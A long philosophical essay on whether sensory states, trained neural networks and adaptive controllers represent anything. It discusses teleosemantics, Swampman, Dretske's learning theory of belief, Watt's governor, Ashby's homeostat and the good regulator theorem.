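Neander reaches the opposite conclusion about the pellet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her theory holds that a sensory state means whatever the sensory system has the function of responding to when it produces that state. The frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things. Nourishment is invisible, so no ancestor's visual system responded to it, and selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no ancestor had. The firing therefore means "small, dark, moving thing", which is true of the pellet, so the frog has seen correctly even though it gets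 no food. Frogs can still make mistakes on this theory, as when damage to the thalamus, a brain region, leads one to snap at the experimenter's hand or its own leg.

Neander argues that her answer suits the science, because researchers explain how amphibians detect prey in terms of visible features. Shea replies that explaining how a toad tracks prey differs from explaining why it does well or badly. If a toad moves to a place full of black specks, it will go hungry, and the fact that it correctly represents the specks as small, dark and moving does not explain why. Neander is probably right about the first kind of explanation and Shea about the second. If so, that is a problem for the view that the frog's history fixes a single meaning regardless of what we want to explain.

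### Fly, or small dark thing?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor turned this disagreement into an objection to the whole approach. Suppose that in the frog's pond, all flies and only flies are small, dark, moving things. A frog that snaps at flies then also snaps at small, dark, moving things, and doing either was equally useful to ancestral frogs. Fodor concluded that nothing in the history of selection favours one description over the other. If the content depends on which description we choose, it is not a natural fact about the frog.

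The usual reply is that selection works through causes, and the prey's dark colour did not nourish the frog. Shea points out that we cannot swap one property for another in a causal explanation just because the two always occur together. This answers Fodor's version of the problem, but Neander described a harder one with an imaginary population of antelopes. A new form of haemoglobin lets them take up more oxygen, so they can live on higher ground, where richer summer pasture makes them healthier and more likely to breed. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects. In the same way, it favoured the frog's detector for responding to small dark things, for helping the frog catch them and for nourishing the frog. Each of the theories has a rule for picking one of these effects, but the rules disagree, so something other than the selection history has to justify the rule.

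Paul Pietroski invented a case to test these rules. The kimu are simple, colour-blind creatures. A mutation then gives some of them a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy. Each morning, the kimu with the mutation climb a hill to see the red sunrise, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps them away from the snorf. On Neander's theory, the brain state means "red", but the theories of Millikan, Papineau and Shea imply that it means something like "no snorf this way". Pietroski finds this absurd, since a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a group of them to see something red.

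Papineau answers that we are imagining the kimu with more of a mind than the story gives them. If they also used the same state to find apples and avoid blood, it would mean "red" on Papineau's theory too, because all those uses would have redness in common. When the state has only one use, "no snorf this way" is a less strange meaning for it. This seems right, and it suggests that we shouldn't expect a detector wired to a single response to have a precise meaning, whether in a frog or a machine.

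Shea accepts some vagueness because nothing in a very simple system determines whether a state means "fly" or "flying nutritious object". Systems with more interacting parts should have more definite contents. Dretske tried to remove a related ambiguity, over whether a state represents a distant thing or the nearby sign of it, by requiring that the system be able to learn new signs. Dennett thinks there is no ambiguity to remove, because the state never had a precise meaning.

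A household smoke alarm that goes off when someone burns toast raises the same problem as the frog. If the alarm's internal state means what its sensor is there to respond to, it means "smoke" and is correct. If the state means what must be true for leaving the house to be worthwhile, it means "fire" and is wrong. Unlike with the frog, however, we can ask the manufacturer what the alarm is supposed to detect.

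### Is a gauge's meaning borrowed?

An assigned function is one that a thing has because its makers or users gave it that job. Many philosophers think that a machine with only assigned functions has only derived intentionality. For example, the needle of a car's fuel gauge can mean that the tank is half full because the gauge has the function of showing the fuel level. The gauge has this function because engineers intended it to show the fuel level, so its aboutness depends on the aboutness of their thoughts. Papineau takes this view of codes and computer languages, and holds that original representation needs natural selection as a "blind" designer.

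Shea agrees that design cannot be a source of underived content, but distinguishes two ways content can depend on people. A programmer can simply decide what a database entry stands for. Alternatively, an engineer can build a system to produce a certain outcome, and what its internal states represent then depends on how they contribute to that outcome.

The dial on the heater that accumulates past error to hold a room at 20 degrees gets its meaning from people, as a road sign does. The heater also has a voltage that stores the accumulated error. Nobody has to decide what that voltage stands for, and an engineer could be wrong about it. The voltage would have its meaning because of how it helps keep the room at 20 degrees, and only the job itself would come from people.

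It is less clear whether an ordinary on-off thermostat is robust enough for Shea's theory. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not qualify, because it responds to only one kind of input, and the thermostat also senses only temperature. But the thermostat brings the room to the same temperature from many starting points, and Shea counts a toy robot that reaches the same position on a line from many starting positions, though only as a weak case.

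Millikan's notion of a derived proper function complicates the argument about the gauge. An octopus has mechanisms that selection favoured for matching its skin to its surroundings. On an unfamiliar sea bed, they may produce a pattern that no octopus has had before. The pattern has no history of selection, but it has the function of hiding the octopus there, which derives from the function of the mechanisms. Millikan explains new thoughts in much the same way. Papineau's example of a new thought is that old tables make good toothpicks, which probably nobody had thought before he wrote it down.

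On this account, selection gave human brains the function of forming useful intentions, and the gauge's function derives from the intention that produced it. The thought about toothpicks also has a derived function, so having one cannot be what makes the gauge's meaning borrowed, or much of human thought would have borrowed meaning too. A better reason is that the gauge gets its function from an intention that is already about fuel, whereas the octopus's pattern gets its function without depending on a thought about anything.

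Engineers' choices can look like selection for past effects. Engineers try several sensors and keep the one that tracks temperature best, and a company goes on making a thermostat because earlier ones worked. But an engineer can also choose a part for something it has never done. Shea imagines a robot that someone designs to find a power source and use the energy to blow itself up. It is good at reaching the power source, but no earlier success explains why it exists. And even when a thermostat stays in production because earlier ones worked, that is because customers want warm rooms, so the explanation still depends on what people want.

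A function is not necessarily borrowed just because people were involved in its history. An experimenter decides which movements earn a monkey juice, but Shea holds that what the monkey learns gives its behaviour a function directly, because the feedback changes what the monkey does. An ordinary thermostat's successes, by contrast, change only what its manufacturer does. A machine whose own successes and failures changed its behaviour would be more like the monkey.

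### A man from a swamp

Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, the molecules there form an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends and talks about philosophy, and nobody notices anything odd. But Swampman has no ancestors and no past, so on a selected-effects theory his heart has no function, and on standard teleosemantic theories he has no beliefs, which most people find very hard to accept.

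Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman's brain states are not representations, however natural it is to think they are. Richmond (2025) explains their reasoning in *What really lives in the swamp*. Scientists need categories whose members are alike for a reason, so that what they learn from some members will hold for others. Human beings resemble one another because of their shared history, but Swampman resembles them only by coincidence. He therefore isn't human, and for the same reason his brain states don't belong in the category of representations.

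Papineau's reply is less drastic. He argues that teleosemantics is a claim about what representation actually consists in, as chemistry is about what water actually consists in, so an imaginary Swampman refutes it no more than an imaginary kind of water refutes chemistry. He admits that if a real Swampman appeared, the theory would be false. He adds that every real representing system has a history of selection, and that in practice nobody can work out a complicated mechanism without asking what its parts are for. This is good advice for investigators, but needing to ask what the parts are for in order to understand the mechanism does not show that their history gives them meaning.

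Richmond thinks that Millikan's reply succeeds against using Swampman as an example of something that represents, but that Swampman is more useful in another role. Physics teachers can show that "observation" in quantum mechanics does not require a conscious observer by asking students to imagine a laboratory in a universe without consciousness, where the same explanations would work equally well. It does not matter that no such universe exists. Swampman lets us remove history in the same way and check whether explanations in cognitive science still work. If they work equally well, history is not part of what "representation" means in those explanations.

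Some philosophers therefore drop history from the theory. Bence Nanay proposes that a trait's function is, roughly, whatever it does that would contribute to the organism's fitness. But as Shea points out against theories of this type, almost anything would help in some circumstances. A future benefit also cannot explain why a system behaves as it does now.

Shea uses a robot in place of a man to argue that history does make a difference to the explanations. An earthquake in an engineer's workshop happens to assemble a robot that moves along a bench and always stops at the same spot. Then a jolt alters one of its settings, and it starts stopping somewhere else. We could say that it now fails to reach its target, or that it has a new target and reaches it every time, and nothing about the robot favours either description. The heater with the inaccurate sensor raised the same difficulty. But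 suppose the robot had been recharging from a power source at the original spot. It is then still running partly because it used to stop there, which gives us a reason to call stopping elsewhere a failure.

The robot needs only a few recharges to acquire this reason, not millions of years of evolution. Swampman could presumably also acquire some contents soon after leaving the swamp. However, Shea's official definition allows staying in existence to create functions only for organisms, and the robot is not an organism. Whether that restriction is justified depends on what is special about living things. The definition does not restrict learning in this way. In another version of the example, the robot's target setting keeps changing at random until the robot happens to recharge. The recharge fixes the setting, and from then on the robot returns to the place where it found power.

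## Does learning give a machine meanings of its own?

Dretske held that learning turns a state that merely carries information into a belief. In *Machines and the mental* (1985), he argued that even the most sophisticated computers lack something essential to a rational agent. They manipulate symbols but have "no access, so to speak, to the meaning of these symbols".

Someone who types 7 + 5 into a pocket calculator may be counting apples or days. The calculator does the same thing either way, so what the symbols stand for doesn't affect how it runs. Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, denied that computers do arithmetic. On this view, they only move electrical impulses around, and people have assigned numbers to the impulses. A symbol carries information only if it is relevant to the thing that manipulates it.

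Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, objected that the word "access" combines two ideas. A state can mean something to an animal even if the animal cannot reflect on what it means. This seems right, and Dretske's theory requires that a state's meaning affect what the animal does, not that the animal reflect on it.

### How a signal becomes a belief

It is hard to see how meaning could make such a difference. Nerve cells make muscles contract, and other nerve cells make those nerve cells fire, so physiology seems to explain every movement without reference to what anything means. In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske answers by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. His later article *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* illustrates the distinction with a computer mouse. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's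 movement. The hardware and programming are the structuring causes, because they are why moving the mouse moves the cursor instead of, say, printing a page.

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, applies the distinction to a thermostat that turns on the heating when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the work of the person who wired the thermostat to control the heater rather than the washing machine.

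Dretske thinks that people who ask for someone's reasons want a structuring cause. If a woman raises her arm to switch on a computer, physiology explains why her arm went up at that moment, while her reasons explain why a certain state inside her produces that movement. The meaning of a state can therefore help explain behaviour without competing with the physiological explanation, provided that it helps explain how the state came to produce the movement.

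Learning can set up a connection of this kind. Butlin sums up Dretske's theory in three conditions, which a system must meet for an output to be an action:

1. Internal states of some type correlate with a feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce outputs of a certain type when it is in those states.
3. This learning happens partly because the states correlate with that feature.

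Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Before learning, the bird's visual system already enters a particular state when red pellets are in view, but this state has no special influence on its behaviour. The bird pecks at various things as it explores. The red pellets taste good, so pecks made in that state tend to be rewarded, and a connection forms between the state and pecking. From then on, the state makes the bird peck. On Dretske's theory, the state now represents red pellets or, as he also put it, the bird believes that there are red pellets in front of it. Since the belief controls the pecking, the pecking is an action.

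The bird can now make a mistake. If someone paints a pebble red and the bird pecks at it, the state has occurred without the thing it has the function of indicating.

The third condition is the least obvious. Suppose an experimenter reads the bird's visual state from an electrode and releases food whenever the bird pecks in that state, whatever is in front of it. The bird will again learn to peck in that state, and the state may still correlate with red pellets. But the correlation does not explain why the bird learned to peck, so the state has not come to represent pellets.

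Dretske also needed an account of desire. As Ludwig explains it, a bird's basic desire for a result, such as a taste, is its tendency to form connections of this kind when a movement brings that result. The bird pecks because it wants the taste and believes there are red pellets there, and both the desire and the belief help explain how the connection arose.

A thermostat meets the first condition because some state inside it correlates with low temperatures. That state also turns on the heating, but the thermostat did not learn to turn it on, so it fails the second condition and therefore the third.

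Dretske used a plant called the scarlet gilia to make the same point about evolution. Paige and Whitham describe in *Individual and population shifts in flower color by scarlet gilia* how its flowers lighten during the season, around the time that hummingbirds leave the area. The remaining pollinator, a hawkmoth, prefers lighter flowers, so plants that change colour reproduce better than those that don't. Butlin points out that something inside the plant must correlate with the season and cause the change. But no gilia learns to do this, so on Dretske's theory the plant has no belief about the season and its change of colour is not an action.

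### Does the meaning do any work?

Ludwig argues that on this theory the state acquires its meaning too late for that meaning to explain anything. The bird's visual state gets the function of indicating red pellets only once learning has connected it to pecking. By then the state already causes pecking, so the connection must be explained by the earlier correlation between the state and red pellets, not by the function. A defender could say that knowing the state represents red pellets at least lets us infer that a correlation with red pellets shaped the bird's behaviour. Ludwig replies that in that case we might as well mention the correlation instead.

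This objection threatens the contrast with computers, because Dretske's complaint was that the meaning of a computer's symbols makes no difference to what the computer does. If Ludwig is right, then strictly speaking the meaning of the bird's beliefs makes no difference to what the bird does either. But their histories still differ, because pellets helped shape the connections in the bird, whereas neither apples nor days had any part in how the calculator came to add. I think this difference is enough to support the contrast, though it is less than Dretske wanted.

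Ludwig's other main objection is that a belief has no single characteristic effect. Someone who believes that a colleague has insulted them might hit the colleague, plan an elaborate revenge or do nothing at all, depending on what else they believe and want. Dretske's story about the bird connects one state to one kind of movement. Dretske could reply that learning gives a state a flexible role in combination with other states, but Ludwig doubts that any coherent alternative to simple reinforcement could do this.

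Neural networks help to answer this doubt. When AlexNet, the image classifier, gets a picture wrong, its training method adjusts connections throughout the network. The effect of one pattern of activity on the output therefore depends on which other patterns are present, and training shapes these combined effects. This shows that a system can learn from simple feedback without tying each inner state to a single response, though it does not show that the network has beliefs.

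### Can intelligence be artificial?

Dretske's theory does not obviously rule out machines, because some machines learn. Dennett asked him about an imaginary robot that makes its own plans and learns from its mistakes. Dretske answered in a letter that "we could (logically) create an artifact that acquired original intentionality", but not one that had it from the moment of its creation. Dennett explains that, on Dretske's view, the engineers' plans give the robot's states only assigned functions, however well the engineers foresee its surroundings. Once the robot has changed in response to those surroundings, its states can have functions that nobody assigned.

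A few years later Dretske seemed to take this back. According to Butlin, *Can intelligence be artificial?* (Dretske 1993) argued that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because genuine intelligence must be a product of learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since *Explaining Behavior* had mentioned learning in connectionist systems, which are artificial neural networks.

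The letter and the 1993 article are consistent if "artificial" describes the intelligence rather than the machine that has it. An artificial lake can contain natural fish. Similarly, engineers could build a machine whose intelligence would come from what it learned, not from what they put into it. Dretske could then deny that intelligence can be artificial and still allow that an artefact can be intelligent. If he meant that no artefact can ever learn, he had changed his mind, and it is hard to see what in his theory would support the new view.

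When engineers make a machine by training it, what they make is harder to separate from what the machine learns. The engineers who train an image classifier choose the pictures, the labels and when to stop. But parents also choose their children's picture books and correct them when they call a panda a bear, and this doesn't make a child's belief about pandas any less the child's own. The third condition requires only that a correlation with pandas help to shape the connection, which can happen even when somebody has planned every detail of the training.

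Dretske's later work used the phrase "original intentionality" more broadly. According to *Robot Intentionality IV*, a set of university course notes, he found it even in a compass, whose needle is about magnetic north, in a weak sense, because magnetic north causes it to point that way. A compass has this intentionality as soon as it leaves the factory, which is inconsistent with the wording of the letter. But the needle only indicates, so on Dretske's terms its reading cannot be false, even when someone holds a magnet next to the compass.

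### When does the lesson end?

Jerry Fodor objected to how Dretske separated learning from error. As Dennett reports the objection, Dretske needs a learning period, in which the state acquires its meaning, and a later period, in which the meaning is fixed and the state can be false. Fodor questioned whether anything marks the end of the learning period.

Whether the bird makes a mistake can depend on when its learning ended. Suppose that it meets only red pellets for twenty days, then sees its first red pebble on day 21 and pecks at it. If its learning ended on day 20, its visual state had come to mean "red pellet", and the peck is a mistake. But if its learning continued until day 30, the state indicated during that time only that there was a red pellet or a red pebble. Perhaps that is what it came to mean, in which case the peck was not a mistake. Nothing about the bird seems to determine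 which date is right.

One way to avoid the problem is to consider what each peck did to the connection instead of when it happened. Pecking at pellets brought food and strengthened the connection, while pecking at the pebble brought nothing and, if it had any effect, weakened it. The bird therefore learned to peck in that state because of the pellets and despite the pebble, so the peck at the pebble was a mistake even if the bird was still learning. This seems a good answer to Fodor, but it brings back the problem of the frog. The pellets strengthened the connection because they were tasty, so perhaps the state means "tasty thing" and not "red pellet".

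For many trained networks, learning has a definite end. Engineers train the network, fix its parameters (the numbers that set the strength of its connections), and then put it to use. If a classifier has learned from photographs of real pandas and later labels a photograph of a toy panda "panda", it has clearly done so after training. The engineers' decision about when to stop training affects the label's meaning only by affecting what the network learns from. This answers the objection that the meaning still depends on an arbitrary decision, since they could have trained the network for another week with toys included. A teacher who ends a course early also affects what the students learn, without deciding what their thoughts are about.

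However, knowing when training stopped does not settle what a pattern means. If every training photograph of a panda also contained bamboo, the pattern might have been useful for detecting either.

### No beliefs at birth

If beliefs require learning, nothing is born with any. Dretske accepted this and wrote to Dennett that he did not think there could be innate concepts or beliefs. His reason was that we cite beliefs and desires to explain patterns of behaviour that an animal acquires during its life.

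Dennett gives the example of a newly hatched cuckoo, which looks round the nest for other eggs and tries to roll them over the edge. Those eggs would produce rivals for its foster parents' attention, so the behaviour clearly has a reason. Dennett asks how far that reason belongs to the chick and how far it explains only why evolution produced chicks that do this. He thinks this is a matter of degree, with the cuckoo near one end and a calculating human murderer at the other, whereas Dretske needs a sharp line that learning allows an animal to cross.

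Dretske's verdict seems acceptable for the cuckoo, which may have no idea what an egg is, but day-old goats are a harder case. In the "visual cliff" experiments of the psychologists Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk, goats of that age refused to step onto a strong sheet of glass with a drop visible beneath it. The glass would have held them, so it is natural to say that they mistakenly took it to be dangerous. But on Dretske's theory, a goat that has not yet learned anything about drops has no belief about the drop, true or false.

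Dennett also argues that if learning can give a state a meaning, evolution should be able to do the same, since natural selection is also a process of trial and error. If a connection in an animal's brain can acquire a function because it proves useful over the animal's lifetime, an inherited connection should be able to acquire one because it proves useful over the lifetime of the species. According to Butlin, Dennett (1991) similarly asked in *Ways of Establishing Harmony* why it has to be learning that matches the inner state and the behaviour to the environment, when evolution or a designer could do it just as well.

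Butlin considers the reply that, without a learning requirement, thermostats and plants would count as agents. Butlin calls this reply unsatisfying, and it does little more than repeat the verdict Dretske wanted. Butlin then suggests that agents may need to be autonomous, meaning somewhat independent of the information that went into making them. This is a better reason for requiring learning, because a machine that only applies what its designers already knew seems less like an agent than one that finds things out. But this reason concerns agency, and it does not explain why a state that depends on information from evolution or a designer could not be about anything.

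The philosopher Elliott Sober's point about selection gives Dretske a stronger reply. If a school admits only children who can already read, its admissions policy explains why everyone in the classroom can read, but not why any particular child can. Perhaps natural selection works like that policy. It explains why the gilias alive today change colour, but not why this gilia does, which is explained by the genes it inherited. Learning is more like teaching a child to read, because it changes the individual. So the correlation with red pellets helps to explain why this particular bird pecks, whereas the correlation with the season explains only which plants survived.

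Sober's point does not exclude design, since an engineer can wire up a particular thermostat because its sensor tracks temperature. Dretske can reply that the correlation works through the engineer's thoughts. If the engineer had wrongly believed that the sensor tracked temperature, the wiring would have been the same. The wiring is therefore explained by a belief about temperature, which is the kind of state the theory is supposed to account for. The contrast is less sharp if the engineer tests the sensor first, because the real correlation then affects the wiring, but it still does so by giving the engineer a belief about temperature.

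### States that are waiting to mean something

McNamara (1993), in *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?*, accepts Dretske's general approach but argues that it leaves designers with more to do than he thought. The argument depends on the difference between acquiring a state that represents something and having a state that starts to represent something. A museum can acquire a famous painting by buying one, but a painting it already owns can also become famous. Similarly, a machine could leave the factory with all the internal states it will ever need. These states would represent nothing at first, but the machine's makers could have chosen them so that they were "destined" to acquire particular, predictable meanings as soon as the machine began to interact with its environment.

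Suppose engineers build a robot with a detector for red pellets of fuel and a learning rule that strengthens whatever connection was active just before its battery charged. They know that the robot will work among red pellets and that the detector will soon come to control its gripper. The detector's state represents nothing on the first morning, but by the afternoon it represents pellets, as the engineers planned.

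The engineers' plan doesn't make this meaning derived. If the robot goes to the wrong address, where the red things that charge its battery are capsules instead of pellets, its state will come to represent capsules, whatever the engineers intended. McNamara sees this as a modest version of the old ambition to build a mind by design, in which the designers can decide in advance what the machine will be able to represent, as long as they let it have some experience.

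But it is unclear how much experience the robot needs. Suppose the engineers set the connection to 99% of the strength at which the detector takes control of the gripper, so that a single success completes it. By Dretske's conditions, the robot then learns to pick up pellets. If they set it at 100%, there is nothing left to learn, and the robot has no belief about pellets even though it picks them up from the start. It is hard to believe that meaning depends on that last 1%. Dretske could say that the first robot's state has meaning only to a slight degree, because the correlation with pellets explains so little of the connection. That seems sensible, but it turns his sharp line into a matter of degree, as Dennett wanted.

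### A network that has learned nothing

Suppose a company trains a classifier and copies its parameters to a new machine. The new machine labels every picture as the original does, and a picture of a panda produces the same pattern of activity in both. But the new machine has never received a correct label or adjusted a connection. If we read the second condition strictly, the pattern represents pandas in the original machine and nothing in the new one.

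Companies routinely train a network once and run copies of it on many other machines. On the strict reading, most of the trained networks people use would have no meanings of their own, even if Dretske is right that learning creates meanings. McNamara's argument would apply only to copies that keep learning, because a copy with fixed parameters will undergo no later learning that could turn its states into representations.

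Some people will take this as a reason to reject Dretske's theory. Ludwig asks us to imagine being convinced that someone has existed for exactly five minutes. We would still be comfortable explaining what this person does by giving their reasons, though they have no history of learning that could have produced those reasons. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* includes Dretske's theory among those that face this sort of difficulty. But the copied network has its parameters because of what happened in training, whereas Swampman owes his structure to chance.

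A defender of Dretske could therefore say that the strict reading counts learners wrongly. Butlin's claims are about particular implementations, meaning a program as it runs on some machine, and by that standard the copy is a new system with no past. But perhaps the network itself is the learner, and it can run in several places at once, as a novel can exist in several copies. This fits how engineers train networks. They often save a half-trained network and continue on other hardware, and it would be odd if the move erased whatever its states had come to mean. If two copies later learn different things, they become two learners with a common past.

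I find another reply more convincing, and it does not depend on how we count learners. The panda pattern leads to the label "panda" in the new machine because the file sets the connections that way, and the file does so because the pattern correlated with pictures of pandas during training. The correlation is therefore a structuring cause in the copy as well, although it acted on a different machine. Unlike the engineer who wires a thermostat, the technician who copies the file does not need to think about what the states stand for, and may not even know that the network sorts pictures. If a random number generator happened to produce the same parameters, no correlation with pandas would explain them, and that machine's states would mean nothing on Dretske's theory.

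This reply requires changing the second condition so that the machine itself need not have learned, as long as its connections come from something that did. One objection is that inherited connections will then count too, because genes are also copies. Sober's point would exclude them, since a correlation shaped the connections in the original network, whereas selection only determined which plants survived. But not everyone accepts Sober's point. Where evolution builds a mechanism in many small steps, each step survives because it was useful, which makes the next step more likely to occur in an animal that already has the earlier ones. Past usefulness then helps explain how a particular animal came to have the mechanism. If that is right, anyone who says that the copied network can be wrong about pandas should also say that the newborn goat can be wrong about the drop.

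## Does a controller that adapts represent what it controls?

The steam-engine governor, which Nagel used as an example, is a controller that does not adapt. In James Watt's version, spinning weights hang on two hinged arms, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve when the arms rise and opens it when they drop.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that Watt's governor controls the engine without representing anything, and offered it as a model of how minds might work. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor that would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the valve, move it, and repeat. In Watt's governor, the arms and the engine influence each other all the time, so there are no such steps.

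Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replies that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed. A speed cannot open or close a valve directly. Watt added the arms to turn the speed into something the valve could use, so the angle stands in for the speed.

Van Gelder had four arguments against this. The first was that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel answers that the word isn't needed, because these explanations all say that the arms rise with the speed and that this closes the valve. Van Gelder's second argument was that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, and adds that something must use the correlated state, as the valve does. Third, van Gelder denied that there is a proper correlation, since the arms lag behind whenever the speed changes. But a representation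 that is late, and so partly wrong, is still a representation.

Van Gelder thought his deepest argument was that angle and speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he considered too subtle for the notion of representation. Bechtel sees no reason why a thing cannot stand in for something it also affects. For example, a driver who believes the car is going too fast will slow it down, so the belief affects the speed it represents.

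Bechtel has the stronger argument here, but standing in for something is an easy condition to meet. He also appeals to Watt's design to explain why the valve counts as using the angle, so the angle has only the function Watt assigned it. And the governor cannot correct its own faults. If a worn hinge makes the arms hang too low at every speed, the engine will run too fast until somebody mends the hinge.

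### An estimate that corrects itself

An adaptive controller can correct some of its own settings. Suppose the plant, the engineers' word for whatever a controller controls, multiplies its input by 2. The controller does not have this number, but it stores an estimate of it, which starts at 1. It chooses the plant's input by dividing the target output by the estimate.

If the target is 10, the controller sends 10 and gets 20. Dividing the output by the input gives 2, so its estimate of 1 was too low. The controller corrects half of the error and tries again with an estimate of 1.5. In a real machine, correcting only half would limit the effect of one bad measurement.

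| Step | Estimate | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6.67 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 5.71 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 5.33 | 10.7 |

According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), learning in this field means estimating such parameters accurately, so any engineer would call the estimate of 1.5 wrong. That judgment requires a reason to compare the estimate with the plant's multiplier, since a number stored in a machine is not wrong just because it differs from some other number.

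One reason to think the estimate represents the multiplier is how the controller uses it. Dividing the target by the estimate produces the target only if the estimate equals the multiplier. On theories such as Papineau's and Shea's, which tie content to the conditions for success, this makes the estimate about the multiplier, and the value 1.5 is false. The estimate's history also supports this, because it moved from 1 to 1.5 in response to the plant's behaviour. The engineer who built the controller may never have known the multiplier, but did decide that the controller should store a number, divide by it and correct it.

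What the controller's estimate represents still depends partly on people, as a faulty sensor shows. If the sensor reports twice the true output, the estimate will approach 4 and the controller will send 2.5. The plant will then produce 5, the sensor will report 10, and the controller will detect no error. An estimate of 4 is false of the plant but true of the plant and sensor taken together, and nothing in the controller's history of corrections gives a reason to apply the estimate to the plant alone. We call it false because somebody wanted the plant's output to be 10, rather than just the sensor's reading.

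### Good control with a false model

A controller can also succeed with a false model when its sensor works perfectly. Suppose the plant still doubles its input, but the controller uses the formula "output = input + 5". For a target of 10, it sends 5 and gets 10. There is no error to correct, so the formula could stay in place for years.

The mistake shows up when the target changes to 20, because the controller sends 15 and gets 30. If it can adjust only the number it adds, that number would have to be 15 instead of 5 to fit this result. The controller moves the number halfway, to 10. It then sends 10, gets 20 and again finds no error, although "output = input + 10" is also false.

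A more flexible controller could use the formula "output = a × input + b" and adjust both a and b. The correct values are a = 2 and b = 0. But as long as the input is always 5, every pair of values for which 5a + b = 10 fits the evidence, including a = 1 and b = 5. Once an input of 15 has also produced an output of 30, only a = 2 and b = 0 fit.

Engineers call the general requirement persistent excitation. *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (2021) defines it with a list of signals, Φ, which here contains the input and the constant 1. There must be some length of time T and some positive number α such that, over every period of length T,

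∫ Φ Φᵀ dt ≥ α I

where I is the identity matrix. This means that no combination of parameter errors can stay hidden for a whole period. A constant input of 5 fails the test, because if a is too low by 1 and b is too high by 5, the errors cancel exactly. When the condition holds, the standard adaptive method drives the parameter errors to zero. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) has a similar example, in which a constant input cannot distinguish two models but an input that rises and falls as a sine wave can.

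The problem also arises outside textbooks. *Decentralized Adaptive Control for Collaborative Manipulation of Rigid Bodies* (2020) describes a controller for robots that move an object together. It proves that the errors in the object's movement shrink towards zero, but cannot show in general that the robots' parameter estimates approach the true values. In practice, engineers ask for movements that mix many frequencies, so that wrong estimates are more likely to cause noticeable errors in the movement.

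This matters for theories that explain truth by success. If the target is always 10, the formula "output = input + 5" guarantees success, so on Papineau's theory it is hard to see why it would be false. Perhaps the controller's state means only that an input of 5 gives an output of 10, which is true. The frog's detector, which triggers only one response, had an indefinite meaning for much the same reason. If the controller has to use one formula for many targets, it makes more sense to take the formula literally, and then it is false. A wider range of uses makes the meaning more definite, so adapting doesn't make it more definite if the target never changes.

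### Who set the homeostat's limits?

A machine can also adapt without estimating anything. The psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby built one in 1948 and called it the homeostat. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position controlled the current the unit sent to the others. These currents moved the magnets. With some settings of the connections, the magnets came to rest near the middle of their range, and with others they swung to the ends.

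When a magnet strayed outside its limits, a relay moved a switch to the next of 25 settings, which Ashby had based on random numbers. The switch kept stepping until the magnet stayed within those limits. With one switch in each unit, the machine had 390,625 possible combinations. If Ashby reversed a connection and made the machine unstable, the switches would step again until they reached a combination that made it stable.

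The setting at which the homeostat stops carries little information about its circumstances. The relay detects only that a magnet has crossed a limit, not what change would help, and many settings may work equally well in the same conditions. The adaptive controller's estimate, by contrast, has a single correct value. The homeostat therefore adapts with very little representation, or perhaps none.

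Ashby chose the homeostat's limits. He could have wired the relays to respond when the magnets were near the middle, and the switches would then have searched for settings that kept the magnets away from it. He meant the limits to correspond to those within which an animal survives. He thought heredity supplies the mechanism in animals, and *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* quotes his remark that the "gene-pattern" can provide something that will tend to adapt to whatever environment acts on it. On a selected-effects theory this difference matters, because natural selection preserved the animal's limits without anyone choosing them. The homeostat is also not harmed by being outside its limits, just as the heater is not harmed by being in a cold room.

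### Must every good regulator be a model?

Ashby later worked on a theorem that might seem to make these examples irrelevant. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, consider a system whose states have fixed probabilities. The regulator acts, and its action and the system's state together determine the outcome. Regulation succeeds if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. If the outcome is always the same, the entropy is zero.

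Conant and Ashby proved that, among the most successful regulators, the simplest always takes the same action when the system is in the same state. In mathematical terms, the regulator's action is a function of the system's state.

To prove this, suppose that a regulator sometimes does one thing and sometimes another in the same state of the system, and that the two actions lead to different outcomes. The regulator could reduce the spread of outcomes by producing the more common outcome more often and the other less often, so it is not among the most successful. If a most successful regulator uses different actions in the same state, they must therefore all lead to the same outcome. It can then drop all but one of them and do just as well.

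For example, suppose a gas fire and an electric fire would each bring a room to exactly 20 degrees on a cold day. A regulator that tosses a coin every cold morning to choose between them is as successful as one that always uses gas, but the weather does not determine its actions. Conant and Ashby accept that such regulators exist and call them unnecessarily complex. The word "every" in their title therefore overstates what they proved, as *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out.

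Thobani (2024) argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that the definition of "model" is also so broad that it includes things nobody would call models. One example is a golf green that slopes so that the ball always ends up in the hole, whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest successful regulator keeps the putter at one angle, say 63 degrees. This angle is a function of the hole's position, but a constant one, so it carries no information about where the hole is. The entropy measure of success is also too easy to satisfy, since a heater that always keeps a room at 50 degrees would count as perfectly successful, whatever temperature was wanted.

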